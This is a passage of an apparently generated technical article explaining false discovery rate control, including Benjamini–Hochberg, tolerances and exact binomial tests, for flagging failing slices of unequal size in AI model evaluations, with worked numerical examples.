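# False discovery rate control when flagging model failures across evaluation slices of unequal size

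## Why scoring many slices produces false alarms

A researcher who tests thousands of hypotheses at once will find some striking results by luck. False discovery rate control is a set of statistical methods that limit the share of lucky results among the ones the researcher reports. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the idea in 1995, when geneticists were starting to measure thousands of genes in small numbers of patients. People who evaluate AI models now face a similar problem when they score a model on many subsets of test data and must decide which bad scores point to a real weakness.

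A slice is a subset of test items that evaluators score separately. It may be one subject in a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), one demographic group, or one category of attack in red teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful output. Usually the data comes with labels that assign each item to a slice, but software can also search for slices. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists several such tools, including SliceFinder (2019), which looks for combinations of features on which a model often errs.

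Evaluators score slices separately because an overall score is a weighted average in which the big slices count most. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so a model strong in biology can outscore a better all-rounder. In *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting answered 55.2% of all questions correctly, but its unweighted average over the 13 disciplines was 48.3%. More than a third of the questions are in science, where it scored 61.7%, while far fewer are in history, where it scored 36.8%.

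### One slice, one test

Suppose a model fails 10 of the 100 items in a slice, an observed failure rate of 10%. These items are a sample, and the true failure rate is the share the model would fail over an unlimited supply of items of the same kind. If the evaluators tolerate a failure rate of up to 5%, the null hypothesis is that the slice is sound, meaning that its true failure rate is at most 5%. Flagging the slice means rejecting this hypothesis and declaring a real failure.

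The standard error, written σ, is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true rate due to sampling alone. For *n* independent items and a true failure rate *p*, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 5% and the slice has 100 items, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 2.2 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many items, because *n* is under the square root. A slice's z-value is its excess over the tolerated rate divided by the standard error. With an observed rate of 10% and a tolerated rate of 5%, the z-value is (10 − 5)/2.18, or about 2.3.

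The formula assumes that items are independent, which is often too strong an assumption. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses earlier work by Miller that computes a standard error for a model's score and adjusts it when questions are grouped, such as several questions about one reading passage.

A slice's p-value is the probability that a model with a true failure rate exactly at the acceptable limit would fail at least as many items as were observed. If the limit is 5%, such a model fails 10 or more items out of 100 about 2.8% of the time, so a slice with 10 failures in 100 has a p-value of 0.028. Evaluators usually flag a slice when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so they would flag this one. With that threshold, a slice whose true failure rate is within the limit has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

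Power is the expected share of truly failing slices that the test flags, and it depends heavily on slice size. Among slices whose true failure rate is 10%, twice the tolerated rate, the test flags more than 95% of those with 400 items, 55% of those with 100, and 24% of those with 25.

Safety suites have low statistical power even before anyone slices them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of eight suites to detect a drop in the rate of harmful output from 1% to 0.5%. It was 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, and 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520. The largest suite, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, reached 59.3%. Power of 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models being compared. Kaur had to assume the harm rates, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but any single category inside these suites has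 fewer items and therefore even less power.

### Two hundred slices

Suppose the evaluators run the 5% test on 200 slices, all of them sound. They should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. If the slices are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about 3, so anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable, and the chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰⁰, less than 1 in 28,000. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes the same calculation for 60 tests and gets three false positives.

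Ten is an upper limit on the expected number of false alarms. A slice whose true failure rate is 1% will seldom look as if it exceeds 5%. Small slices also produce false alarms less than 5% of the time because failures come in whole numbers. In a slice of 25 items, three failures give a p-value of 0.13 and four give 0.034, so a slice needs at least four failures to be flagged. Two hundred sound slices of that size would produce about seven false alarms.

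When some slices do fail, the share of flags that are false depends partly on slice size. Suppose that 40 of the 200 slices have a true failure rate of 10% and the other 160 have a rate of 5%. If each slice has 100 items, the test flags about 22 failing slices and four or five sound ones, so about 17% of the flags are false. If each slice has 25 items, it flags nine or ten failing slices and five or six sound ones, and the false share rises to about 37%. The chance of flagging a sound slice rises only slightly, from 2.8% to 3.4%. The false share rises mainly because the test has less power on smaller slices and so detects fewer of the failing ones.

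### Two ways to count the errors

Suppose the evaluators flag *R* slices, of which *V* are sound. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in the audit (*V* ≥ 1). The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of *V*/*R*, the share of flagged slices that are sound, with the ratio counted as zero when nothing is flagged.

If every slice is sound, every flag is false, so *V*/*R* equals 1 whenever there are any flags, and the FDR equals the family-wise rate. When some slices truly fail, *R* can also include correct flags. An audit with one false flag among twenty then counts as a full error under the family-wise rate, but only as a twentieth of an error under the FDR. The FDR therefore never exceeds the family-wise rate and is often far lower. A method that limits only the FDR can accept weaker evidence from each slice and so catch more real failures. Under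 suitable conditions, a simple rule that sorts the p-values is enough to limit the FDR.

The family-wise rate, the chance of even one false alarm, suits decisions in which a single wrong flag is enough to cause harm. A developer might withhold a model because of one failing category, or an auditor might publicly accuse a named company of unfairness. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) used a family-wise standard to test whether a classifier for harmful TikTok videos treats language groups equally. Because there were only three groups to compare, the standard made real differences only slightly harder to detect. With 200 slices, real failures would be much harder to detect, since keeping the family-wise rate at 5% requires very strong evidence for each flag, and 25 items can rarely provide it.

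The FDR suits triage. If a flag means that an engineer reads the transcripts and writes another hundred prompts for that category, one wasted investigation in ten is tolerable. The length of the list also matters, since two false flags make a list of four nearly useless but hardly matter in a list of fifty. *Why Prompt Optimization Works* prefers the FDR for exploratory work because it is much less conservative.

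The FDR is the proportion of flags that are false, averaged over hypothetical repetitions of the audit. If an audit that holds the FDR at 10% flags ten slices, more than one of those flags may be false, and the FDR doesn't identify which ones. The FDR also doesn't count failing slices that go unflagged. In safety testing, a missed failure may well do more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to set a looser FDR target or collect more items for small slices.

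### How unequal real slices are

The examples so far have used slices of equal size. Some benchmarks have equal or nearly equal slices, such as the SafetyBench subset in Kaur's review, which has seven categories of 300 questions each, but in many benchmarks the slice sizes are far from equal.

The disciplines in *SuperGPQA*, which has 26,529 questions, range from 143 questions in sociology to 9,838 in science. The 72 fields within them range from 50 questions, in fields such as veterinary medicine, to 2,845 in physics. At equal accuracy, the veterinary score has a standard error about seven and a half times as large as the physics score. The imbalance arose because science and engineering yielded more questions that passed the quality and difficulty checks, even though the benchmark's makers started from a similar number of reference books for each subfield. On sociology, DeepSeek-R1 beat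 OpenAI's o1 by 67.1% to 64.3%. That is a difference of four questions out of 143 and less than one standard error of either score, although the makers argue that the small disciplines still separate strong models.

Translation projects can leave some slices with very few questions. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tests models in Latvian and Giriama, has 57 questions on professional law and one on anatomy, so a model's anatomy score can only be 0% or 100%.

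Safety suites tend to have many small slices. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) spreads 5,694 risky prompts over 314 categories, about 18 per category. Some differences are large enough to detect even at that size. Claude 3 Sonnet refused more than 90% of requests for automated decisions about insurance eligibility and fewer than 20% of those about housing eligibility, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because a refusal rate near 50% on 18 prompts has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each category was built from five to ten base prompts, each reworded in two further styles, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. A standard correction that Kaur applies to such clusters divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the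 cluster size and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of three and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, 18 prompts provide as much information as nine independent ones.

*ALERT* (Tedeschi, Friedrich et al., 2024) tests models on about 15,000 red-team prompts in 32 categories, with at least 100 prompts in each. It labels a model safe in a category if at least 99% of its answers are safe, and unsafe or highly unsafe otherwise. GPT-3.5 scored below 99% in 18 categories. Its 80.9% on cannabis is a clear failure, but two of the other scores were 98.90% and 98.94%. Those two could have fallen below 99% by chance, since the standard error near 99% is 0.2 points even with 2,000 prompts. In a category of 100 prompts, two unsafe answers are enough to lose the safe label, which happens 26% of the time to a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1%. Across 32 such categories, that model would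 lose the label in eight or nine on average.

When slices differ in size, the worst-looking one is often just the smallest. Subasi and Chudziak's audit measured how often the TikTok classifier wrongly marked acceptable clips as harmful. The rate was 9.9% for Vietnamese clips, 8.7% for English clips and 16.7% for clips in which the software had detected no language. That last group had 74 clips, but only 12 were acceptable, and the 16.7% came from two mistakes. The 95% confidence interval (a range of true rates compatible with the data) ran from about 5% to 45%. The comparison with English gave a p-value of 0.59 and had a power of only about 11%, so the audit could neither confirm a disparity at this stage nor rule one out.

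### Ten slices as a running example

The table below describes an imaginary model on ten slices, again with a tolerated failure rate of 5%. The standard errors assume a true failure rate of exactly 5%.

| Slice | Items | Failures | Observed failure rate | Standard error (points) | z-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 580 | 5.8% | 0.22 | 3.67 |
| B | 2,500 | 160 | 6.4% | 0.44 | 3.21 |
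| C | 900 | 63 | 7.0% | 0.73 | 2.75 |
| D | 400 | 28 | 7.0% | 1.09 | 1.84 |
| E | 400 | 22 | 5.5% | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| F | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 2.18 | 2.29 |
| G | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 2.18 | 0.00 |
| H | 25 | 4 | 16.0% | 4.36 | 2.52 |
| I | 25 | 1 | 4.0% | 4.36 | −0.23 |
| J | 25 | 0 | 0.0% | 4.36 | −1.15 |

The standard error is about 0.2 points for A, 2.2 for F and 4.4 for H. Slice H has the highest observed rate in the table, more than three times the tolerated rate, but it also has the largest standard error, tied with I and J. With one fewer failure, its rate would have fallen to 12% and its p-value would have risen to 0.13. Slice A exceeds the tolerated rate by only 0.8 points, yet the evidence against it is the strongest of the ten. Sorting by observed rate puts H first and A sixth, while sorting by z-value puts A first and H fourth. Slices C and D have the same observed rate but quite different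 z-values, only because C has more items.

The z-values are slightly misleading for the smallest slices. Converting a z-value to a p-value usually relies on the bell curve, which would give H a p-value of 0.006. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.034, so H is weaker evidence than its z-value suggests. For A, the exact p-value is about 0.0002, close to the bell-curve value.

Finding no failures in a small slice is also weak evidence that the true failure rate is low. Kaur points out that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.57%. The same calculation for the 25 items of slice J gives 11%, more than double the tolerated 5%. Slice A, by contrast, almost certainly has a true failure rate above 5%, but probably not by much, and whether it deserves a flag depends on how the evaluators state the null hypothesis.

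## What counts as a failing slice

To state the null hypothesis, evaluators must choose a baseline failure rate and decide how far a slice's failure rate may exceed it before the slice counts as failing.

### Choosing the reference value

The simplest reference value is a fixed threshold, such as the 99% rate of safe answers that ALERT requires in every category. The threshold is the same for every model and does not change when evaluators add or drop other slices.

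Evaluators looking for a model's weak spots may prefer to compare each slice with the model's own average. The imaginary model in the ten-slice table fails 873 of its 14,475 items, or 6.0%, so slice A, at 5.8%, is slightly better than average. But A contains 69% of the items, so it largely determines that average. Comparing A with only the other nine slices removes this overlap and widens the gap, to 5.8% against 6.5%. If every slice counts equally, the average is 6.7%. Evaluators who call a slice "worse than average" need to specify which average they mean.

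This standard is relative, so a model that fails 30% of the items in every slice has no failing slices. Even an excellent model will nearly always have some, because unless all its slices have exactly the same true failure rate, at least one must be worse than average, and evaluators will find it with enough data.

After an update, developers usually want to know whether the new model does worse on a slice than the earlier one did. Both models can answer the same items, so comparing them item by item gives a sharper result than comparing two separate scores. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one model got right. Suppose *b* items went from right to wrong and *c* went from wrong to right. If the update did no harm, each change was equally likely to go either way, so *b* behaves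 like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

If the earlier model failed six of the 100 items in slice F and the new one fails ten, the p-value depends on which items each model failed. If the new model fails the same six and four more, all four changes are for the worse, and the p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. If its ten failures are all on different items from the original six, there are 16 changes, ten of them for the worse, and the p-value is 0.23. For a model with about 50% accuracy whose update changes the result on 10% of items, Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing of results by item overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

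### Any excess, or an excess that matters

The null hypothesis in that test is that accuracy did not fall at all, so with enough items the test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3 70B after storing some of the model's working memory at lower numerical precision. Accuracy over about 20,000 questions fell by 0.3 points, with a p-value of 0.025. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, with a standard error of 0.19 and a p-value of about 0.00002.

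In earlier work, Dutta and colleagues treated accuracy differences of up to 2% as negligible. Kübler and colleagues criticise that figure as arbitrary and point out that it ignores sampling error. They are right that a rule based on the observed drop alone would have missed a real loss in the 8B model. But the same numbers are also strong evidence that the true loss is less than 2 points, which Dutta and colleagues would have considered negligible. Kübler and colleagues also accept that a model with some loss of accuracy can still be useful if it runs more efficiently.

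A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it, and practically significant when it is large enough to matter. Depending on the size of the slice, a result can be one without the other. With a fixed threshold of 5% and no tolerance beyond it, a slice of 10,000 items with a true failure rate of 5.5% gets a p-value of 0.05 or less about 72% of the time. A slice of 25 items with a true failure rate of 10% does so only a third as often, even though its excess over the threshold is ten times as large. With a million items, even a true rate of 5.1% would almost certainly lead to a flag.

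Biologists have run into the same problem. *Multiple Testing Of Composite Null Hypotheses With High Dimensional Count Data* (Asare, Rudra and Habiger, 2026) revisits a study that looked for bacteria associated with the growth of wheat. The total count for each kind of bacterium ranged from 7 to 911. Tests for any association at all flagged abundant bacteria with negligible associations and missed rarer ones with substantial associations. This led to the wrong conclusion that the bacteria associated with growth were much like the bacteria usually present. Sun and McLain (2012) had found a similar problem in data on California schools, in *Multiple Testing of Composite Null Hypotheses in Heteroscedastic Models*.

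The usual remedy is to build a tolerance into the null hypothesis. Suppose the evaluators keep 5% as the reference rate but decide that an excess of up to 2 percentage points doesn't matter. The null hypothesis becomes "the true failure rate is at most 7%". Like "at most 5%", this is a composite null, meaning that it covers a range of values. *Null regions*, a paper that puts several kinds of hypothesis test in one framework, calls this approach minimum-effect testing and describes it as an attempt to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is too weak to matter.

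The next table shows the same ten slices under both nulls. The new z-values use standard errors calculated for a true failure rate of 7%, and the p-values come from exact binomial tests.

| Slice | Items | Observed failure rate | z-value, null "at most 5%" | z-value, null "at most 7%" | p-value, null "at most 7%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 5.8% | 3.67 | −4.70 | >0.99 |
| B | 2,500 | 6.4% | 3.21 | −1.18 | 0.89 |
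| C | 900 | 7.0% | 2.75 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| D | 400 | 7.0% | 1.84 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| E | 400 | 5.5% | 0.46 | −1.18 | 0.90 |
| F | 100 | 10.0% | 2.29 | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| G | 100 | 5.0% | 0.00 | −0.78 | 0.84 |
| H | 25 | 16.0% | 2.52 | 1.76 | 0.09 |
| I | 25 | 4.0% | −0.23 | −0.59 | 0.84 |
| J | 25 | 0.0% | −1.15 | −1.37 | 1.00 |

Slices A, B and C had the three highest z-values against 5%, but they provide no evidence of failure against 7%, because none of their observed rates is above 7%. Slice A, previously the strongest candidate, now has the lowest z-value, and its 10,000 items are good evidence that it is sound. Slice H now ranks first, followed by F.

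However, neither H nor F has a p-value below 0.05. A tolerance keeps large slices from being flagged for trivial excesses, but it adds no information about small ones. With 25 items and a limit of 7%, a slice needs at least five failures for its p-value to fall below 0.05, and a slice with a true failure rate of 16% has five or more only 37% of the time.

So H has the largest excess in the table but only moderate evidence behind it. *Simultaneous One-Sided Tests with Application to Education Evaluation Systems* (Han, Dalal and McCaffrey, 2012), which assessed schools in Pennsylvania, added a "controversy" penalty to its decision rule for cases like this, where the size of an effect and the strength of the evidence point in different directions.

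### What rescaling does to a tolerance

Sun and McLain recommended using an indifference region, a range of effects too small to matter, to reduce unimportant discoveries. They also warned that standardising, the usual next step in multiple testing, is likely to "distort the scientific question" when the null hypothesis is a range.

Let μ be a slice's true excess over 5% and σ its standard error. The slice's z-value then varies around μ/σ with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by σ doesn't change the null μ ≤ 0, because μ/σ ≤ 0 exactly when μ ≤ 0. But it turns the null μ ≤ 2 points into μ/σ ≤ 2/σ, a cutoff that changes with slice size.

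| Slice | Standard error (points) | A 2-point tolerance, in standard errors | Failure rate allowed by a tolerance of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 9.2 | 5.2% |
| C | 0.73 | 2.8 | 5.7% |
| F | 2.18 | 0.9 | 7.2% |
| H | 4.36 | 0.5 | 9.4% |

Evaluators who set one tolerance on the z-scale would therefore unintentionally hold slices to different standards. A tolerance of one standard error allows a failure rate of 9.4% in slice H but 5.2% in slice A, solely because A has more items.

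Z-values alone can't fix this. Suppose every slice's true excess is three times its standard error, so all the z-values vary around 3. The true excess is then 0.65 points for A, 2.2 for C, 6.5 for F and 13 for H. Slice A is well within the 2-point tolerance and the other three are beyond it, but nobody could tell which is which from the z-values without also knowing σ. According to *Large-Scale Multiple Testing of Composite Null Hypotheses Under Heteroskedasticity* (2023), standardising in this setting may severely affect the power of the procedure.

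### Giving each slice its own limit

The distortion argument rules out a single tolerance on the z-scale. It doesn't rule out p-values, as long as the evaluators calculate each one at that slice's own limit. Slice A's z-value of 3.67 is far below its limit of 9.2, while H's 2.52 is well above its limit of 0.5. For a one-sided null, this amounts to measuring every excess from 7% instead of 5%, which is how the ten-slice table handles it. (The z-values there are a little closer to zero than this comparison implies, because the standard error is about 17% larger at 7% than at 5%.)

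Such a p-value is valid, meaning that a sound slice gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and likewise for any other cutoff. The chance of seeing at least a given number of failures rises with the true failure rate, so calculating the p-value at 7%, the highest rate that counts as sound, covers the worst case. This holds for slices with 25 items and for slices with 10,000.

Sun and McLain considered two-sided nulls, in which the true effect may lie up to a set distance on either side of zero. Shifting the starting point cannot turn that range into "at most zero", but p-values can still be calculated at the edge of the range. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (Zhao, Small and Su, 2017) shows that these p-values are valid. The objection therefore applies to methods that pool the z-values and compare them all with one shared null distribution,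 and is much weaker against methods that need only a valid p-value from each slice. *Heterocedasticity-Adjusted Ranking and Thresholding for Large-Scale Multiple Testing* (Fu, Gang and colleagues, 2019) separately claims that standardising can reduce power even when there is no tolerance.

Worst-case p-values can make failing slices harder to detect. *Multiple Testing of One-Sided Hypotheses with Conservative p-values* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) calls a p-value exact if, when the null is true, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and conservative if it is valid but small values turn up less often than that. Slices well inside the tolerance have very conservative p-values. With a limit of 7%, a slice whose true failure rate is 5% gets a p-value of 0.05 or less about 0.7% of the time if it has 25 items, 0.4% of the time if it has 100, and almost never if it has 10,000.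 *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) notes that many procedures designed for exact p-values become more cautious when p-values are conservative. It proposes using what is known about each p-value's distribution to recover some of the lost power.

The caution reduces power because the evaluators still correct for every slice they tested, including those that had no real chance of causing a false alarm. In an extreme example from Zhao and colleagues, two of 100 tests have p-values of 0.001 and the other 98 have p-values close to 1. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.1, too large to conclude that even one null is false. Zhao and colleagues propose keeping only the p-values at or below a cutoff such as 0.5, dividing them by the cutoff, and correcting only for the tests that remain. In the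 example, 0.001 becomes 0.002, and multiplying by the two remaining tests gives 0.004.

The proof requires the divided p-values to remain valid, but they may not for very small slices, because failures come in whole numbers. In a slice of 25 items with a true failure rate of exactly 7%, three failures give a p-value of 0.25 and two give 0.53, so the slice needs at least three failures to pass a cutoff of 0.5. If it passes, its p-value is divided by 0.5, which doubles it. The doubled p-value is 0.055 or less about 11% of the time, twice as often as it should be. The method is safer for slices with hundreds of items.

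Evaluators can also base the test on a typical sound slice instead of the worst case. Asare and colleagues describe a version that averages the false-alarm rate over the whole tolerated range, but they warn that it can be hard to compute and that the result depends on how common each tolerated effect is assumed to be. Seo and colleagues estimate these frequencies from the data and then recalculate the p-values. In their simulations, this raised power substantially when many p-values were conservative and otherwise performed about as well as existing methods.

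The distortion argument does apply here, because the method of Seo and colleagues assumes that the standardised effects of all sound cases follow one distribution. This is unlikely to hold when slices differ in size. A true failure rate of 5% is about eight standard errors below a 7% limit in a slice of 10,000 items, but only 0.4 standard errors below it in a slice of 25. If most of the sound slices are large, the recalculated p-values for small slices may be too low.

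### Who sets the tolerance, and for which harms

No calculation can determine how much failure is acceptable. Every slice will pass if the tolerance is wide enough, while a test with zero tolerance will eventually flag any slice slightly over the reference rate, given enough examples. The people accountable for the consequences of failure, such as a regulator or those responsible for a product's safety, should set the tolerance with advice from specialists in the harm concerned. Statisticians can tell them how much data they would need to test a given tolerance.

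The detailed rules for what counts as failing can matter as much as the main threshold. Sparks (2015), in *Federal Report Roundup*, summarises a study of American schools under the No Child Left Behind Act, which required schools to make adequate yearly progress. Between 2003 and 2005, 80% of schools in some states failed to do so, against fewer than 1% in others. The gap came mainly from subtle differences in state policy and had little to do with academic standards or test difficulty.

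Evaluators should also fix the tolerance before they see the results. In the ten-slice example, raising the tolerance from 5% to 7% removes the evidence that slices A, B and C are failing. A developer who set the tolerance afterwards could raise it to clear an embarrassing large slice, and a hostile auditor could lower it to flag one.

Evaluators have good reason to let the tolerance vary with the severity of the harm. The limit in every ALERT category is one unsafe answer in a hundred, which may be acceptable for questions about cannabis but not for questions about nerve agents. Unlike slice size, severity is a reason for different standards that evaluators can defend.

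Evaluators can also account for severity through the harm a mistake would do. A standard approach to multiple testing assumes that the harm of a false alarm, relative to that of a missed failure, is the same for every hypothesis. *Capturing the Severity of Type II Errors in High-Dimensional Multiple Testing* relaxes this assumption and builds the severity of errors into the calculation. The relative harm determines how much evidence evaluators should require before they act. If a missed failure would be disastrous, they can accept weaker evidence without changing the tolerance, which defines which slices count as failing.

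Strict limits are hard to enforce with small slices. If the limit is 0.1%, a single failure in 25 prompts gives a p-value of 0.025. But a model with a true failure rate of 1%, ten times the limit, will have no failures in 25 prompts 78% of the time.

Evaluators may therefore want to reverse the hypotheses for the gravest harms and presume that a slice is failing until the data show otherwise. *Null regions* also covers such tests, under the names equivalence and non-inferiority testing. Rejecting the null would mean clearing a slice, and the false discovery rate would be the expected share of cleared slices that are failing. Clearing a slice this way takes a lot of data. Kaur calculates that ruling out a 1% harm rate with a 5% risk of error requires 299 prompts without a single harmful answer. The same calculation gives about 3,000 prompts for a 0.1% rate.

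## How the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure chooses slices

Once every slice has a valid p-value, evaluators need a cutoff for deciding which slices to flag. With 200 slices, a fixed cutoff of 0.05 produces too many false alarms, while the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.05/200 misses nearly all moderate failures in small slices. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a cutoff that depends on the p-values themselves. When more slices have small p-values, the cutoff is higher, so each slice needs less evidence to be flagged.

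### The rule

Suppose there are *m* slices and the evaluators want an FDR of at most α, such as 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call them *p*(1), *p*(2), …, *p*(*m*).
2. Find the largest *k* for which *p*(*k*) ≤ *k*α/*m*.
3. Flag the *k* slices with the smallest p-values, or none if no *k* meets the condition.

With ten slices and a target of 5%, the cutoffs rise from 0.005 to 0.050 in steps of 0.005. The table applies them to the ten-slice example, with the null hypothesis "at most 5%". One column uses exact binomial p-values, and the other uses p-values calculated from the z-values with the bell curve.

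| *k* | Cutoff | Slice and exact p-value | Slice and bell-curve p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | A, 0.0002 | A, 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.010 | B, 0.0011 | B, 0.0007 |
| 3 | 0.015 | C, 0.0053 | C, 0.0030 |
| 4 | 0.020 | F, 0.0282 | H, 0.0058 |
| 5 | 0.025 | H, 0.0341 | F, 0.0109 |
| 6 | 0.030 | D, 0.0480 | D, 0.0332 |
| 7 | 0.035 | E, 0.354 | E, 0.323 |
| 8 | 0.040 | G, 0.564 | G, 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.045 | I, 0.723 | I, 0.591 |
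| 10 | 0.050 | J, 1.000 | J, 0.874 |

With exact p-values, C is the last slice to meet its cutoff, so BH flags A, B and C. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.005 and flags only A and B. If the evaluators tolerate failure rates up to 7%, BH flags nothing, because the smallest p-value, H's, is then 0.09.

Because step 2 uses the largest rank that meets its cutoff, BH can flag a slice that misses its own cutoff. If the target were 7%, F's cutoff would be 0.0280, just below its p-value of 0.0282. But H would meet its cutoff of 0.0350, so *k* would be 5 and BH would flag both F and H.

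Benjamini and Hochberg also describe the rule as a choice of p-value cutoff, *t*. If the evaluators flag every slice with a p-value of at most *t*, they should expect no more than *mt* false alarms, even if all the slices are sound. Dividing *mt* by the number of flags gives a cautious estimate of the share of flags that are false. BH picks the *t* that produces the most flags while keeping this estimate at or below α. In the example, stopping at C gives three flags and an estimate of 10 × 0.0053/3, or 1.8%. Continuing to H would give five flags and an estimate of 6.8%, which is above the target.

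### Why the rule limits the FDR

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof for independent tests by calculating how much one sound slice can add to the FDR.

Let *r* be the number of slices BH flags when one sound slice's p-value is replaced with zero. If BH had already flagged that slice, lowering its p-value doesn't change which slices are flagged, so the original run also had *r* flags. BH therefore flags the slice in the original run exactly when its real p-value is at most *r*α/*m*.

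The number *r* depends only on the other slices. If the tests are independent, it therefore reveals nothing about this slice's p-value, and the chance that the p-value is at most *r*α/*m* is simply *r*α/*m*. When BH does flag the slice, it makes up 1/*r* of the list. Its average contribution to the false share is

(*r*α/*m*) × (1/*r*) = α/*m*.

The *r* cancels, so each sound slice contributes the same amount however long the list is. Summing over all *m*₀ sound slices gives an FDR of (*m*₀/*m*)α, which is the share of slices that are sound times the target. In the earlier example, where 160 of 200 slices are sound, a 5% target gives an FDR of at most 4%.

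The argument requires valid p-values. It also requires the sound slices to be independent of each other and of the failing ones, which is doubtful when slices share items. The failing slices can be bad to any degree, and their results may depend on one another. If a sound slice has a conservative p-value, as small slices and slices well inside the tolerance do, it contributes less than α/*m* to the false discovery rate. The guarantee still holds, but some of the permitted error goes unused.

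### Estimating the share of sound slices

If the evaluators knew that 80% of the slices were sound, they could run BH with a target of 5%/0.8 = 6.25% and still keep the FDR at 5%. They usually don't know this share exactly, as *Multiple testing* (2026) points out, so adaptive versions of BH estimate it from the data.

John Storey proposed estimating the number of sound slices from the large p-values. Failing slices rarely have p-values above 0.5, while about half of the sound slices do if their p-values are exact. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore gives a rough count of the sound slices. A later refinement adds one before doubling. This addition is used in the proof that the adaptive procedure limits the FDR for any number of independent slices.

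In the ten-slice example, G, I and J have exact p-values above 0.5. Doubling that count of three gives an estimate of six sound slices, so each cutoff becomes *k* × 0.05/6. D's p-value of 0.048 meets the sixth cutoff of 0.050, and the procedure flags six slices instead of three. Adding one to the count before doubling raises the estimate to eight sound slices and lowers the sixth cutoff to 0.0375. F, H and D then all miss their cutoffs, and the procedure again flags only A, B and C. With only ten slices, a single p-value on the other side of 0.5 can change the result considerably, but the added one hardly matters when there are several hundred.

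A tolerance can make the estimated number of sound slices useless. When the null hypothesis is "at most 7%", eight of the ten p-values exceed 0.5, mostly because those slices are well inside the limit. The estimate is then 2 × (8 + 1) = 18 sound slices, although there are only ten slices in total. Unless the evaluators cap the estimate, the adaptive cutoffs are stricter than those of ordinary BH.

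### The bell curve and small slices

With the bell-curve p-values, BH flags H and F as well as A, B and C. D narrowly misses, with a p-value of 0.033 against a cutoff of 0.030. The only change from before is the method of calculating p-values.

The exact list is the reliable one. The bell-curve p-value for H is about a sixth of the exact one, so sound slices of that size can get a p-value that low about six times as often as they should. The step in the proof that relies on valid p-values then fails. The discrepancy is a factor of 2.6 for F, which has 100 items. It is less than two for A, which has 10,000 items, and doesn't change the decision there.

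The usual fix is a continuity correction, which subtracts half a failure from the count. It raises the p-values of both H and F to about 0.0195, still below the fifth cutoff of 0.025, so BH would still flag them. The correction accounts for failure counts being whole numbers, but not for the skew of the binomial distribution at low failure rates, which makes unusually high counts more common than the bell curve implies. Exact binomial tests are easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the approximation for small slices.

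### Which p-values a small slice can reach

Exact p-values have a drawback, however, which is that they change in large steps when a slice is small. A 25-item slice has a p-value of 0.034 with four failures, 0.0072 with five and 0.0012 with six. If BH flags ten of 200 slices, the cutoff is 0.0025, so a 25-item slice needs six failures to be flagged. With a true failure rate of 10%, it has six or more only 3% of the time. A 100-item slice needs 13 failures, and with the same true rate it has at least that many 20% of the time.

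Some slices are so small that BH will almost never flag them. The anatomy slice of *LAG-MMLU* has only one question. If the tolerated failure rate is 5%, a wrong answer gives a p-value of 0.05, the smallest possible for that slice. Even then, BH would flag the slice only if it also flagged every other slice in the benchmark.

Comparisons between two models run into this limit sooner, because only the items on which the models differ provide evidence. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, compared how six models respond to pressure, using McNemar's exact test on paired items. In a planning calculation where one model shows a behaviour on 30% of items, the other never does, and the p-value cutoff is 0.001, the power was 1.7% with 20 items and 92% with 50. When *b* items differ, all in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵇ, so at least 11 items must differ for it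 to fall below 0.001. With 20 items, the models are expected to differ on only six.

*DiscreteFDR* (Durand, Junge and colleagues, 2019) describes software for discrete data and illustrates it with a comparison of two medical treatments in nine populations. In one population, only four of 280 patients responded to either treatment, so Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, could produce only five different p-values, the smallest of them 0.048. At a 5% target, BH found no differences in any population, while a method designed for discrete data found differences in two.

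### Recovering some of the lost power

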